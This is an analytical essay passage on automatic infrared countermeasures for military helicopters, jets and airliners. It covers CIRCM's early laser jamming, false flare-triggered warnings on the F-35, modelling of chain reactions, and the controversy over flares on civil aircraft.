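Common Infrared Countermeasures (CIRCM), a laser jammer that Black Hawk crews tested in Alabama in 2019, can act even earlier than automatic flares. It starts jamming while the missile warner is still confirming the detection. The US Army wanted a directed infrared countermeasure (DIRCM) light enough for helicopters that had only flares, and it now plans to put CIRCM on its entire helicopter fleet.

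### Jamming on suspicion, flares on declaration

CIRCM consists of two lasers, two turrets that aim them, and a processor. In the 2018 tests it took its warnings from the Common Missile Warning System (CMWS), an ultraviolet system that the Army had once withdrawn because of false alarms. According to DOT&E's report for that year, when CMWS detects a probable threat, it sends tracking data to the CIRCM processor, which turns the turrets towards the threat and jams it while CMWS continues to evaluate the detection. If CMWS then determines that the threat is a real missile, it alerts the crew by sound and on a cockpit display, and releases flares.

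| Warner's assessment | Laser | Flares | Crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable threat | Jams | Held back | Not yet alerted |
| Real missile | Continues to jam | Released | Alerted |
| False alarm | Presumably stops | Held back | Not alerted |

Neither stage requires action from the crew. In the trade journal JED's *US Army Awards CIRCM Full-Rate Production Contract to Northrop Grumman* (2021), the Army's product manager, Lieutenant Colonel Preston Pysh, says that the warner and the laser "work together autonomously and do not require crew interaction", and that the crew is notified of what they do. In DOT&E's account, however, the system alerts the crew only when it declares a threat, so the laser could fire at a false alarm without the pilots knowing. Pysh may have meant that alert, or a separate status light that DOT&E does not mention.

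On the Cognitive Cockpit's scale, the laser works at level 5, where the computer acts and the pilot can interrupt. But during the first stage no alarm has sounded, so the pilot has no reason to interrupt. The only practical control is to switch the laser off beforehand.

### Why the laser can start on weaker evidence

Under the threshold rule, a system can act on weaker evidence when responding to a false alarm does less harm. For flares, the harm is mainly the lost salvo. A laser runs on electricity and can fire again at the next alarm, so a false start does almost no harm and the threshold is close to zero.

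The rule also assumes that no better evidence will arrive in time. CIRCM responds to a probable threat with its laser at once, but waits a second or so for the alarm to be confirmed before flares are released, which saves a great many flares. Suppose, as an invented example, that the warner passes on 100 probable threats for every alarm it declares. At Hovland's rate of one false alarm every two hours, that would be 50 probable threats an hour. If each one released a salvo, six salvos would last about seven minutes, whereas the laser could respond to all 50.

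Starting early matters most at short range. In the 1 km engagement described earlier, the flares reach full brightness only half a second before the missile arrives. Militarnyi's *Entire U.S. Army Helicopter Fleet to Be Equipped with CIRCM Laser Systems* (2026) gives the laser's automatic response time as under half a second but doesn't specify when the count starts. If it starts when the warner passes on a probable threat, 1 second after launch, jamming begins at about 1.5 seconds, roughly when the flares leave the aircraft and a full second before they are brightest.

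A working laser also reduces the benefit of flares. Suppose it defeats nine in ten of the missiles that would otherwise hit (another invented figure, since the Army classifies the real one). In Hovland's example, flares raised the chance of surviving a detected missile from 10% to 91%. With the laser, they would raise it only from 91% to about 99%, a tenth of the original benefit. Wasting a salvo would also do a tenth as much harm, because a later missile would face the laser too. The aircraft should therefore still release flares at the same alarms if losing flares is the only harm from a false alarm.

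Fires on the ground are just as harmful when the helicopter has a laser. Without one, a false release is worthwhile as long as its total harm stays below roughly 1/1,200 of the harm of losing the aircraft and the people in it. With this laser, the limit drops to about 1/12,000. A crew with a good jammer therefore has more reason to hold back flares over a town.

This calculation assumes that the laser and the flares fail independently, which may be wrong. Testers at China Lake in California measured the jamming both with and without flares, but DOT&E's public report does not include the results for the combination.

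Army officials have also described the laser and flares as a sequence. In AFCEA's *All Army Aircraft Types Simultaneously Receive CIRCM*, Colonel Kevin Chaney, who managed the Army's aircraft protection programme, says that if the laser is not working "we can use" flares, or a combination of the two. DOT&E does not describe any check on whether the laser is working before flares are used. The system dispenses them when the warner declares a missile, and it would probably be hard to tell in the remaining second or two whether the jamming had succeeded.

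### What the beam could do by mistake

The harm from a false start is small but not zero. Over a town, many of the sources that trigger false alarms in an ultraviolet missile warner are man-made, so a laser that fires before the alarm is confirmed will sometimes point at a place where people are working. DOT&E's 2018 and 2020 reports on CIRCM do not discuss eye safety. JED identifies the light source as a quantum cascade laser, which usually emits in the mid-infrared. The front of the eye absorbs most light in that band, which lowers the risk to the retina but does not rule out burns to the surface of the eye. The danger depends on the beam's power, its width at a given distance and how long it stays on one spot, none of which DOT&E gives.

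A jamming beam could conceivably also set off the laser warner on another aircraft, though DOT&E's reports on these systems record no such case. They do describe a test of a related problem, in which engineers placed competing sources in the turret's field of view to see whether the laser stayed on the true target. The test used an Army combination of CMWS with another laser jammer, and the public summary does not give the results.

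### From missile ranges to the fleet

The Army spread the 2018 tests over several sites because no single one could reproduce a whole engagement. Engineers in laboratories in Ohio, Florida and California timed the handover from the warner to the laser and measured the effect of jamming on real missile hardware. Helicopters flew against missile simulators in Alabama and New Mexico and over the clutter of Houston. Testers in Utah fired live missiles at CIRCM equipment that was not installed in an aircraft. The Army postponed tests over coasts and snow until the following year.

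DOT&E concluded that CIRCM generally performed as intended. The turrets turned to the locations that the warner gave them, and the lasers jammed effectively.

Reliability was less certain. The Army required an average of 214 hours between failures, and the tests measured 115. If failures come at random, the chance of completing a mission of t hours with an average of M hours between failures is

P = e^(−t/M)

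For the Army's typical 11-hour mission, 214 hours gives the required 95%, and 115 hours gives about 91%. DOT&E cautioned that there were too few flights to judge whether CIRCM met the requirement, but thought it was on course to do so.

The full operational test followed on Black Hawks in 2019 and added foliage, mountains, coasts and snow. In its 2020 report, DOT&E judged CIRCM effective against shoulder-fired missiles and heat-seeking missiles fired from vehicles, and found its reliability acceptable. It also reported that electromagnetic interference from the Black Hawk's own equipment made the tracker jitter, which could weaken the jamming or make the system restart. The Utah firings could hardly have revealed this fault. The Army introduced workarounds while it developed a solution.

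DOT&E also criticised the control panel because its switches were hard for the pilots to reach, and the Army began to redesign and move it. Easy access to the switches matters more for this jammer than for most equipment because the pilots' main control over the first stage is switching it off.

Defense News' *US Army's next-gen protection system for helos cleared for full-rate production* reports the Army's count of successes against live missiles at White Sands, New Mexico: 12 against single missiles, four against two at once, and one against four at once. The count does not include failures or the total number of firings. Even if the system succeeded in 12 of 12 attempts, its true success rate could be as low as 78% at the usual 95% confidence level. Most of the statistical evidence therefore comes from laboratory tests, including thousands of simulated runs with CIRCM hardware reported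 by the Department of Defense (2019).

The U.S. Army's report to Congress, *Common Infrared Countermeasures (CIRCM)* (2022), records approval for full-rate production on 13 April 2021 and reliability that "continues to exceed requirements". It gives no updated average, so outsiders cannot tell how far the figure rose above 115 hours. At that time the Army planned to buy 1,781 systems at about $2.8 million each, including development. Engineers were also preparing a better laser to counter missiles that a major military power might use.

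In September 2026, the Army awarded Northrop Grumman a $4.8 billion contract for more of the systems. *Army pays nearly $5 billion for massive defensive upgrade to helicopter fleet* (Nieberg, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who confirmed the plan to equip every Army helicopter but declined to say how many systems were in the field. According to Militarnyi, Northrop Grumman reported that it had delivered more than 700 systems and that more than 550 helicopters had been fitted, about one in seven of the nearly 3,700 the Army had in 2023.

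These helicopters have flown more than 30,000 operational hours with CIRCM, according to GovCon Wire's *Northrop Grumman Lands $4.8B Army Contract for CIRCM Missile Defense Systems*. At Hovland's illustrative attack rate, they would face about 15 missile attacks in that many hours in a war zone. But the operational hours were not necessarily flown in combat, and neither the Army nor the company has described a specific case of CIRCM defeating a missile.

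### The laser that came before it

CIRCM's predecessor, the Advanced Threat Infrared Countermeasure (ATIRCM), had tested so poorly that the Army sent CMWS to war with flares alone. The Army revived the jammer in 2008, when missile encounters in Iraq and Afghanistan surged. A general gave the engineers 16 months to get it onto helicopters, and Edwards reports that they did it in 14, reaching the first Chinook unit in November 2009. Army engineer David Sears told Edwards that the system proved far more reliable than anyone had expected. ATIRCM therefore stayed in service for 16 years, although it was a stopgap.

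The older system's main drawback was its weight, which Militarnyi gives as 72.5 kg on a Chinook, compared with 22.6 kg for CIRCM. Only the Chinook could carry the older system. Edwards's account explains how ATIRCM confused a missile's seeker but not how much confidence in a warning was needed before the laser fired, so it is unclear whether this jammer also acted before the alarm was confirmed.

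ATIRCM's history shows that a jammer should not be judged by one set of tests. The Army stopped testing it in 2005 because it performed badly, but after 2009 it worked well enough to stay in service beyond its planned life. The praise for it comes from the office that ran the programme, but its long service supports that praise, since the Army would have had little reason to keep maintaining such a heavy system if it often broke down.

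### The Navy's lasers

The US Navy instead adapted the Air Force's Large Aircraft Infrared Countermeasures (LAIRCM) for Marine Corps helicopters. Its infrared warner compares two bands and steers a laser turret. DOT&E's *Department of the Navy Large Aircraft Infrared Countermeasures (DoN LAIRCM)* covers tests of an upgraded version on the CH-53E, a heavy transport helicopter, from December 2014 to July 2015. When the processor detects a missile, it alerts the crew and directs the turret at the same time. The document does not describe the laser firing before a detection is confirmed.

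DOT&E judged the system effective in most environments but not "operationally suitable", the term for equipment that a unit can keep working and use in practice. The upgrade added gunfire and laser warnings that exceeded their requirements, and it did not degrade the missile warning or the jamming. However, the upgraded system averaged 26 hours between mission failures, against a requirement of 130. Pilots had to look down into the cockpit to use the control unit when flying demanded their full attention. Manuals and training did not adequately explain how to restart the system in flight, so crews could accidentally lose their protection. The smart cards needed to maintain and reprogram the system were becoming obsolete. DOT&E also asked for more testing after an unplanned loss of satellite navigation caused unexpected faults on one flight.

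A figure of 26 hours is worrying for a crew that relies on automatic protection, even if the jammer works well against missiles when it is running. By the formula above, the chance of completing a four-hour flight without a failure is about 86%, compared with 97% at the required 130 hours.

A failed sensor is more dangerous if the crew does not notice it. The Army adopted the Navy's system for its Apaches to meet an urgent request from special operations forces, and DOT&E's *Army Integration of the Department of the Navy (DON) Large Aircraft Infrared*, from 2017, found it effective on that helicopter. But several sensors failed in the theatre of operations after a software update. The only indication was visual, and DOT&E warned that crews might fly with a failed sensor despite the Army's workaround. A crew that missed the indication could not tell whether the system was silent because there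 was no threat or because a sensor had failed. The first software fix failed its aircraft test.

Moving the same equipment to other helicopters was also harder than expected. The laser mounts broke on the Black Hawk, and the sensors were in the wrong places on the Chinook. The Army halted both installations for redesign.

A newer Navy system, the Distributed Aperture Infrared Countermeasure (DAIRCM), uses one central laser to feed several small beam directors around the helicopter. According to DOT&E's 2019 report, the processor notifies the crew and starts the laser when it detects a missile. Preliminary tests on two types of helicopter indicated that the system could defeat shoulder-fired missiles. The programme began with an urgent request in 2015 and was meant to bypass slow procurement, but D'Urso (2026), in *Leonardo DRS to Produce DAIRCM Defensive System for USMC UH-1Y and AH-1Z*,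 reports that low-rate production for two Marine helicopter fleets began only with a contract in November 2026.

| System | Laser starts | Crew learns of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| CIRCM | On a probable threat | On declaration |
| Navy LAIRCM | On detection of a missile | At the same time |
| DAIRCM | On detection of a missile | At the same time |

DOT&E describes each system in only a few sentences, and the Navy's processors may well evaluate detections in stages too. As described, though, the Navy's system always alerts the crew when the laser engages a threat, while the Army's may alert the crew later or not at all. The Army's arrangement gains time and spares pilots many alarms, and in the Illinois experiment frequent false alarms made people worse at their other tasks. However, it also leaves pilots knowing less about what their aircraft is doing.

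### Warners that learn from examples

A laser jammer that fires before the alarm is confirmed still depends on the missile warner to identify suspicious sources. Newer warners do part of this with machine learning. Engineers give the software many examples of missiles and harmless sources, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers until it separates the two well. The trained software still needs a threshold for treating a source as suspicious. A 2008 paper by Altinigneli and Gadaleta already presented two such methods based on neural networks, one of which used measurements in each infrared band over time.

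The Army's current example is BAE Systems' 2-Color Advanced Warning System (2CAWS), which replaces CMWS in the same space on the aircraft. BAE Systems (2024) reported that it had delivered 400. BAE Systems' *2-Color Advanced Warning System* (2020), a brochure, places the learned algorithms in the central processor, where they are used to detect missiles against cluttered backgrounds. It also attributes better detection and fewer false alarms to improved "declaration and discrimination algorithms". The learned algorithms thus help determine whether a detection is a missile, which determines when the aircraft releases flares and probably when it starts the laser.

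The rest of the chain is largely unchanged. The brochure advertises compatibility with the Army's existing pilot interfaces and countermeasures. With the ALE-47, the mission data file still sets the salvo and the crew still chooses the mode. Neither BAE document describes a warner that keeps learning in flight. The brochure's phrase "rapid threat updates" suggests that engineers prepare new versions on the ground and load them, as they do with mission data files.

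However, a learned classifier is harder to check than a written rule. An engineer can calculate how fast the light from an approaching missile should brighten and check that the software applies the rule correctly. Testers of a trained network mostly have to show it examples and count its mistakes, and live missiles to test with are scarce. Good results in the desert are weak evidence of how the network will perform near a harbour or a steelworks if the test examples included neither.

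DOT&E's *Limited Interim Missile Warning System (LIMWS)*, a report on the Army's urgent purchase of 2CAWS, found the system effective enough to support operations. The Army had reduced the planned testing to finish sooner, and the system flew too few hours for testers to judge its reliability with confidence. Testers also collected data on false alarms, but DOT&E kept the details for a classified report.

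In its public account, DOT&E attributes the advantage over CMWS to the infrared sensors and does not mention machine learning. The sensors may account for most of the advantage. In *Dual Colour Missile Approach Warning System (DCMAWS) for Fighter Aircraft*, India's defence research agency, DRDO, also promises few false alarms from comparing two infrared bands, without mentioning learned software. Someone would have to run old and new algorithms on the same recordings to separate the effect of the software from that of the sensors. BAE's statement that 2CAWS has defeated missiles in combat does not settle the question because it includes no details of any engagement.

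Learning plays a larger role in the Army's next warning system, the Improved Threat Detection System. JED's *Northrop Grumman in Frame for US Army's ITDS* (2025) describes it as "threat agnostic", with algorithms that help to cue countermeasures. This presumably means the software looks for behaviour typical of any threat instead of matching a list of known missiles. The Army took the opposite approach in 2005, when it shortened CMWS's threat list while trying to reduce false alarms. A broader definition of a threat should catch unfamiliar missiles sooner, but it could also flag more harmless sources as threats.

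The Army wants this warner to recognise drones, rocket-propelled grenades and gunfire as well as missiles. How the software classifies a threat then affects the choice of response as well as the alarm. If it misclassifies a grenade as a heat-seeking missile, it can waste a salvo even though the attack is real.

The first phase of testing ended in May 2025 after just over 51 hours of flight. Even with no false alarms, the testers could have concluded with 95% confidence only that false alarms occur less than about once every 17 hours, and only in places like those where they flew. Taylor (2026), in *Improved threat detection system to be developed for U.S. Army*, reports that Northrop Grumman received a second-phase contract in May 2026. According to Defense Daily's *Northrop Beats Out Lockheed To Continue Developing Army's Improved Threat Detection System*, ten prototypes are due in fiscal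 year 2027, and the Army hopes to start fielding the system in fiscal year 2029.

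## How one aircraft's flares can trigger another's alarm

Flares can cause false alarms because a flare appears suddenly as a small, very hot point in the sky, much like a rocket motor. If a missile warner misclassifies another aircraft's flares as a missile while its own dispenser is in automatic mode, one release could lead to another. US testers found this kind of false warning on the F-35 stealth fighter, but they did not report a chain of releases.

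### The F-35's false warnings

The F-35's Distributed Aperture System (DAS) consists of six infrared cameras spread around the aircraft. They feed a display in the pilot's helmet that shows the view in any direction, including down and behind, according to *F-35 Continues to Stumble*, an article by the US watchdog group POGO. The system also warns of missiles, and StrategyPage's *Electronic Weapons* (2013) compares it to the missile warners on other aircraft.

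The warning is especially important because the standard F-35 has no laser jammer against heat-seeking missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ThNDR for Lightning*. Northrop Grumman was developing one with its own money, hoping the services would ask for it.

In its report for 2013, DOT&E described a high rate of false missile detections when the test aircraft or others in its formation released flares. Because the DAS could not distinguish flares from missiles, DOT&E called the warning system "ineffective" and said it left the pilot less aware of the situation. The public report doesn't give the false alarm rate, the number of flares or the distance between the aircraft.

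After releasing flares at one missile, a pilot needs to know whether another is coming. A warning system that mistakes each flare for a missile cannot provide that information, so there is some basis for calling it "ineffective," though the word is strong.

Testers were still working through early versions of Block 2B, the first F-35 software meant for combat, at the time. DOT&E noted that the programme was already preparing software corrections for faults in the targeting camera and the navigation system, but it mentioned no such work on the flare problem.

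### Why a flare can resemble an approaching missile

DOT&E did not explain the confusion, but it could arise because warning systems identify missiles by their steady bearing and growing brightness, and a flare also grows brighter for up to a second before reaching full strength. After that, an aircraft's own flare should be easier to recognise because it falls behind and fades with distance.

A flare from an aircraft ahead is harder to recognise. Air resistance slows the flare sharply while the aircraft behind keeps flying towards it. If the aircraft behind flies at 250 metres per second and the flare has almost stopped 1 km in front of it, the aircraft will pass the flare in 4 seconds. The flare's bearing hardly changes, and by the earlier formula its signal grows by about 50% per second, as a missile's would 4 seconds from impact. Since a flare burns for around 4 seconds, it could resemble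 a missile for most of that time.

In that position, the warner would need another clue, such as the balance between two infrared bands or a message that a friendly aircraft had just released flares.

### No documented fix

A year later, DOT&E found that the DAS still had high false alarm rates and displayed targets that did not exist, "even in later versions of software". DOT&E did not mention flares this time, so the remaining false alarms may have had other causes. Business Insider's *The F-35's onboard software system is having even more problems* quotes Thomas Lawhead, an Air Force civilian on the F-35A programme, who called the missile warnings "still a little too sensitive". His description is much milder than DOT&E's, but it confirms that false missile warnings continued after the 2013 tests.

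A review of the programme in June 2014 found that 1,151 of nearly 1,500 deficiency reports were not fully resolved. Of these, 151 concerned mission-critical faults with no acceptable workaround. DOT&E does not say whether the flare confusion was among them.

Duplicate target tracks, like false missile warnings, can spread from one aircraft to another. DOT&E's 2016 report describes this problem in the F-35's sensor fusion software, which combines measurements from all the aircraft's sensors into one picture. The software often displayed several tracks for a single target, and when F-35s shared these false tracks over their data link, the errors multiplied across the formation. In early tests, pilots coped by switching off some sensors, which DOT&E considered unacceptable in combat.

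Later public reports give only indirect evidence of whether the flare problem was fixed. In 2017, DOT&E predicted in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* that the programme would finish its main development phase with many deficiencies still open. In 2020, DOT&E reported that the total had not changed much since that phase ended, because testers kept finding new problems. The programme could therefore have fixed the flare problem without the total falling. DOT&E's public summary for 2024 explains that its detailed findings on the F-35's effectiveness went into a classified report in February of that year. The Pentagon approved full-rate production the following month. DOT&E also says that new processors will support more electromagnetic warfare software, but this does not show that the missile warnings have improved.

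Lockheed Martin has had more than a decade to correct the problem and may well have done so, but these reports do not document a fix.

### The runaway loop that commentators imagined

When the 2013 findings became public, an unnamed commentator went beyond them, describing an F-35 that detects a missile, releases flares, mistakes them for another missile, and keeps releasing more until it has none left. TLAR (2014) quoted the passage on a military pilots' forum.

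Such a loop would require the dispenser to release flares on a DAS warning without the pilot's approval, and to keep doing so. DOT&E described only the false warnings. *F-35 Mission Systems Design Development and Verification*, a technical paper on Lockheed Martin's website, lists the DAS separately from the electronic warfare and countermeasures system, so a DAS warning does not necessarily cause a flare release. It is reasonable to infer that a badly designed automatic system could loop this way, but the public findings are not evidence that an F-35 ever did.

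The forum's anonymous users disagreed about how serious the problem would be. One wrote that the F-15 fighter also has an automatic setting, but that nobody uses it because it would waste all the flares and chaff. Another said C-130 transport crews never had the problem. The conversation stopped when a third user warned that it was getting too close to secrets.

TLAR also objected, fairly, that if a wingman (another pilot in the formation) releases flares at a real missile, it might be useful for nearby aircraft to release theirs too. This makes more sense if the wingman has seen the missile than if the wingman's dispenser has merely responded to an alarm. At Hovland's illustrative rates, only one such alarm in a thousand is real, and the second aircraft's own warner would detect 97% of missiles anyway, so copying the release helps only with the other 3%. Even if every missile fired at the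 wingman were equally dangerous to the second aircraft, the expected gain would be slightly smaller than the loss from the wasted salvo.

### How a chain grows or dies out

Let m be the average number of further releases that each release triggers. One false alarm causes one release, which triggers m more on average. These trigger m² more, and so on. When m is below 1, the average total is

1 + m + m² + m³ + … = 1/(1 − m)

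When m reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and a chain can continue until the dispensers are empty.

If four aircraft are in automatic mode and each release has a 20% chance of triggering each of the other three, m is 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the average total is 2.5 releases. If that chance is 40%, m is 1.2. The table uses these invented probabilities to show the average number of releases in each round.

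| Round | 20% chance (m = 0.6) | 40% chance (m = 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Original false alarm | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 2.07 |
| Average total | 2.5 | Limited only by the flares on board |

Even at the smaller value, chain triggering uses up flares noticeably faster. If each aircraft has a false alarm every two hours, chain triggering raises its average release rate from 0.5 to 1.25 salvos an hour, so six salvos last about 5 hours instead of 12.

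At 40%, many chains still die out by luck. A chain ends if each of the other three aircraft either does not respond or responds and starts a chain that ends. The chance x of this satisfies

x = (0.6 + 0.4x)³

which gives x ≈ 0.56. The other 44% of false alarms would set off a chain that keeps going until flares run short. If each aircraft carries six salvos, the average total passes all 24 of them after nine further rounds. A round takes about 2 seconds, counting declaration and the flares' build-up, so the formation could be defenceless in about 20 seconds.

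Larger formations are more vulnerable. Four aircraft reach m = 1 at a triggering chance of 33%, but twelve reach it at 9%. DOT&E's testers found that an aircraft's own flares also caused false warnings. If a release in the formation of four also has a 20% chance of triggering the aircraft that made it, m rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the average total doubles to five.

The formula probably exaggerates long chains, because it treats each trigger as independent. A dispenser that is already running a flare programme might ignore new alarms until it finishes, which would shorten the chain. The formula also leaves out pilots, who could switch to manual dispensing.

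### Other kinds of fratricide among countermeasures

Fratricide occurs when one friendly system harms or interferes with another. In the worst cases, automated air defences kill friendly crews. Countermeasures can interfere with friendly aircraft in several ways, which need different remedies.

| Kind | What goes wrong | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| False triggering by flares | The warner takes a flare for a missile | Better discrimination, or notice of the release |
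| False triggering by a friendly missile | The warner detects a real missile that is not attacking | Tracking its course, or notice of the launch |
| Interference between jammers | One transmission disrupts another system | Coordinating frequencies, directions or times |
| Flare strike | A burning flare hits a friendly aircraft | Spacing and restrictions on release |

The F-35 tests are a documented example of false triggering by flares, both an aircraft's own and those of others in the formation.

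A warner can raise a false alarm over a friendly missile, launched by a wingman or by troops below, even when it correctly identifies the object as a missile. Software that separates flares from rocket motors does not help in this case. The warner has to determine where the missile is going, and it has few measurements in the first second of flight. This is easier when the aircraft fired the missile itself, because its computer has the time and direction of the launch.

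Two radar jammers on friendly aircraft could interfere with each other's receivers, or with a friendly radar. The jitter in the Black Hawk's laser tracker was a related fault, though it came from the helicopter's own equipment rather than another jammer. It shows that friendly equipment can weaken an aircraft's protection without setting off an alarm.

A flare can hit another aircraft even when both aircraft's missile warners work correctly. In the example above, the aircraft behind closes on the flare at 250 metres per second, so the flare could strike it as well as set off a false missile alarm. The heat could damage an engine or the canopy. An automatic dispenser adds to this risk if it releases flares without checking for aircraft behind.

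### Ways to break the chain

Because the total depends on 1/(1 − m), a modest reduction in m can lower it greatly. If better software halves the triggering chance in a formation of four from 40% to 20%, a chain that could empty the dispensers becomes one that averages 2.5 releases. Halving the chance again lowers the average to about 1.4. Raising the warner's threshold would also reduce the triggering chance, but, as usual, it would make late or missed detections more likely.

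Aircraft could also report their flare releases over a data link, so that missile warners on other aircraft can account for flares at that place and time. The F-35 already has a link for sharing what its sensors detect, though in 2016 DOT&E reported that the link often dropped messages and passed on false tracks. If a message were lost, the second aircraft's warner would have to classify the flare without it. A false message could be worse, because it might cause the warner to ignore a real missile.

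An inhibit blocks a response for a short time. The simplest kind would make a warner ignore new detections for a few seconds after its own aircraft releases flares. This would stop the aircraft from reacting to its own flares, but a missile fired from 2 km away arrives in about 5 seconds, so the aircraft could lose most of its warning of a second shot. It would be safer to ignore detections only from the directions where flares are burning. Another safer option would be to limit how many salvos the dispenser may release automatically within a certain time, so that the pilot still hears every warning and can release more flares by hand.

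Formation rules need no new equipment. Doubling the distance between aircraft cuts the signal from a flare to a quarter, but makes it harder for pilots to watch over each other. Commanders could instead have only some of the aircraft fly in automatic mode. If two of the four do and the triggering chance is 40%, a release by one can automatically trigger only the other, so m falls to 0.4 and the average total to about 1.7. The other two then depend on their pilots' reactions if someone fires at them from close range.

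Pilots can more easily stop a chain of releases than veto a single one. A missile fired from 1 km leaves at most half a second for a decision, while the runaway chain in the illustration takes about 20 seconds to use up the flares. A pilot who notices the chain can switch the dispenser to manual before the flares run out. But the chain is hard to recognise, because several gunners firing at the formation would also cause several alarms and bursts of flares in quick succession.

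## Flares over populated areas and the dispute about airliners

On 13 September 2016, a US F-15C fighter released 13 flares in four minutes over southern New Hampshire while intercepting another aircraft in an unannounced exercise. The aircraft's unit, the 104th Fighter Wing (2016), debriefed the mission and attributed the release to pilot error in an announcement the same day. It did not mention an automatic mode or explain the error. The pilot could have pressed the wrong switch or left the dispenser in the wrong mode, so the case is not evidence for or against automatic dispensing.

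The wing also said that there was never any risk to people or property on the ground. This is right about the risk of fire. The aircraft was about 5,000 feet up, and a flare that burns for 4 seconds falls only about 80 metres (260 feet) in that time, plus whatever the dispenser's push adds, so these flares went out more than a kilometre above the ground.

### The forest fire at Warren Grove

A flare released from a low aircraft can still be burning when it lands. On 15 May 2007, two F-16s from the New Jersey Air National Guard were training over the Warren Grove range when they made an unscheduled "show of force", a low, fast pass meant to impress an enemy. One pilot released several flares below the range's minimum height of 500 feet. They started several fires, one of which spread beyond the range. That fire burned more than 17,000 acres and destroyed four homes, according to Air & Space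 Forces Magazine. News 12 New Jersey's *Military concludes Pinelands fire caused by pilot error* reports that the fire also damaged more than 50 other homes.

Air Combat Command's *New Jersey F-16 accident report released* (2007) attributes the fire to pilot error, made worse by poor communication. Conditions that day ruled out flares at any height, but the range control officer had not passed this on. The pilot had not mentioned flares to the officer or the other pilot before the flight.

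An automatic release at the same height would have started the same fire, and a dispenser has no information about dry forest or the day's restrictions unless someone provides it. But no published investigation seems to trace a ground fire or an injury to an automatic release. That may be partly because crews switch off the automatic mode where they expect no missiles, as the Chinook manual instructs for take-offs and landings. Small fires in a war zone may also go uninvestigated. Automatic flares could therefore harm bystanders, but nobody outside the armed forces can quantify the risk.

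After the New Jersey fire, the Air Force opened a claims centre for residents. In peacetime and in its own country, the operator of the flares could be held responsible for the damage.

### Why Mombasa changed the argument

On 28 November 2002, attackers fired two shoulder-fired missiles at an Israeli charter airliner leaving Mombasa, Kenya, with 271 people on board. Both missed, probably because the attackers fired too early, according to the US Air Force paper *Shoulder Launched Missiles (A.K.A. MANPADS)* (Whitmire, 2006).

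The Congressional Research Service found only six suspected attacks on large airliners between 1978 and early 2006, including the one at Mombasa, and the evidence for most of them was disputed. Two of the aircraft crashed, killing everyone on board, three were damaged without deaths, and one escaped unharmed. The attacks before Mombasa happened in war zones, where the attackers may have thought the aircraft were carrying military supplies. At Mombasa, people believed to have links to al-Qaeda targeted holidaymakers in a country at peace, 14 months after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

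A year later, a missile hit a DHL cargo aircraft leaving Baghdad and destroyed its hydraulic controls. The crew steered it back to the airport by varying the thrust of its two engines. The two attacks gave governments considering protection evidence that terrorists had the missiles, were willing to use them on civilians, and could hit a large jet.

Israel decided to act before it lost an aircraft. Arik Ben-Ari, then acting head of the country's Civil Aviation Administration, told The Media Line, "We don't have to wait until, God forbid, something happens." In the United States, Congress pressed the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to adapt military equipment for airliners.

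Airlines were much less keen. Their American trade body, the Air Transport Association, accepted that the danger was extremely serious, but argued that officials should rank it against every other threat before spending so much on it. According to *The Complexities of Civil CounterMANPADS* (Gerold, 2005), the association also suspected that the companies selling the equipment were driving the programme.

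### Flight Guard and the objection to flares

Israel's first choice was Flight Guard, a military system adapted for the national airline, El Al. When its sensors detect a missile, the system warns the crew and releases flares automatically. Israel had fitted the first aircraft by the end of 2005, at a cost of $1 million, according to AFP's *El Al installs anti-missile systems* (2005).

The designers had tried to make the flares safe over towns. Mahnaimi and Gadher reported in *El Al Jets Given Missile Defense over Heathrow Airport* that the flares burned for only two or three seconds and gave off little visible light. People in the programme told the Israeli business newspaper Globes that the system would not release flares below a safe height (*FAA refuses to approve civilian aircraft anti-missile systems*).

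The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) refused to approve the system, and one fear was that a flare could damage the airliner or another aircraft nearby. Mallinder (2006) reported in the newspaper European Voice that Switzerland banned aircraft with the system after one entered its airspace in February 2006. Beck reported in *Europe objects to El Al's anti-missile shield* that a Swiss official said any such aircraft found at a Swiss airport would be grounded. Israeli defence sources called the European objections odd.

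Britain allowed the system, and its regulator told FlightGlobal that no British or international rule barred an Israeli aircraft certified by Israel. But a union representing 30,000 Heathrow workers pressed the authorities to explain what risks the system posed to its members, according to *El Al flares alarm UK union*, a Flight International report copied to an airline forum. In the same report, a senior certification expert raised the possibility of an accidental release on the ground.

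The most serious risk was probably an accidental release on the ground. A flare that burns for three seconds falls about 45 metres, so one released a few hundred feet up should burn out in the air, and the Israelis had some reason to call the fear of ground fires exaggerated. On the ground, however, a fault could send burning flares among fuel trucks and baggage handlers. A height limit on release should prevent this, but only if it works. None of these reports describes a fire or an accidental release from Flight Guard, so regulators were assessing a possible risk.

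The height limit protects people near the runway but leaves the people on board less protected, because an airliner that has just taken off is already within reach of a missile.

In *Flares, infrared beams and computer software*, a magazine survey of airliner protection, Costin (2011) explains that armed forces had not faced these objections because they do not regard fires on the ground in war zones as a hazard. But people also lived under the flight paths into Baghdad and Basra, and they had much less say than the Swiss over what aircraft could drop on them.

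The Civil Aircraft Missile Protection System (CAMPS), from Saab Avitronics, Chemring Countermeasures and Naturelink Aviation, was another design, meant to remove the fire hazard altogether. It released decoys made of a pyrophoric material, which reacts with air and gives off heat without a conventional flare's high temperature. Cooler decoys answer the objection about fire, but not Costin's two others, that decoys do little against the latest missiles and that systems built around them raise many false alarms.

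Israel scrapped Flight Guard because of the bans and the cost, when El Al had it on only a handful of aircraft. Israel then chose a laser jammer called MUSIC, which does not release flares. In 2009, the press reported a $76 million contract with the manufacturer, Elbit Systems, to protect the aircraft of El Al and two other Israeli airlines.

### The US trial of lasers on airliners

DHS began its own programme in January 2004 with three teams. One, led by United Airlines, proposed decoys and a small radar to help detect the missile. The FAA worried about the decoys and thought the radar might interfere with navigation and satellite equipment. DHS dropped this team and continued with two laser jammers. Northrop Grumman's Guardian was based on the Air Force's jammer for large transports. BAE Systems' JetEye was based on ATIRCM, which the Army later put on its Chinooks.

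As on military aircraft, a missile warner pointed the laser at the threat. Rediess (2008), in *Counter-MANPADS Programs*, a briefing by the DHS programme manager, describes a system that alerts the pilots and notifies the ground but needs no action from the pilots. A Chinook crew trains to choose a mode, disconnect the warner over a town and add flares by hand. DHS did not ask airline pilots to do any of this, so the airliner's system was more automatic than the helicopter's. It was also less dangerous to people below, which made the loss of human control easier to accept.

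DHS set demanding targets. The table compares them with the results that became public.

| Measure | DHS target | Public result |
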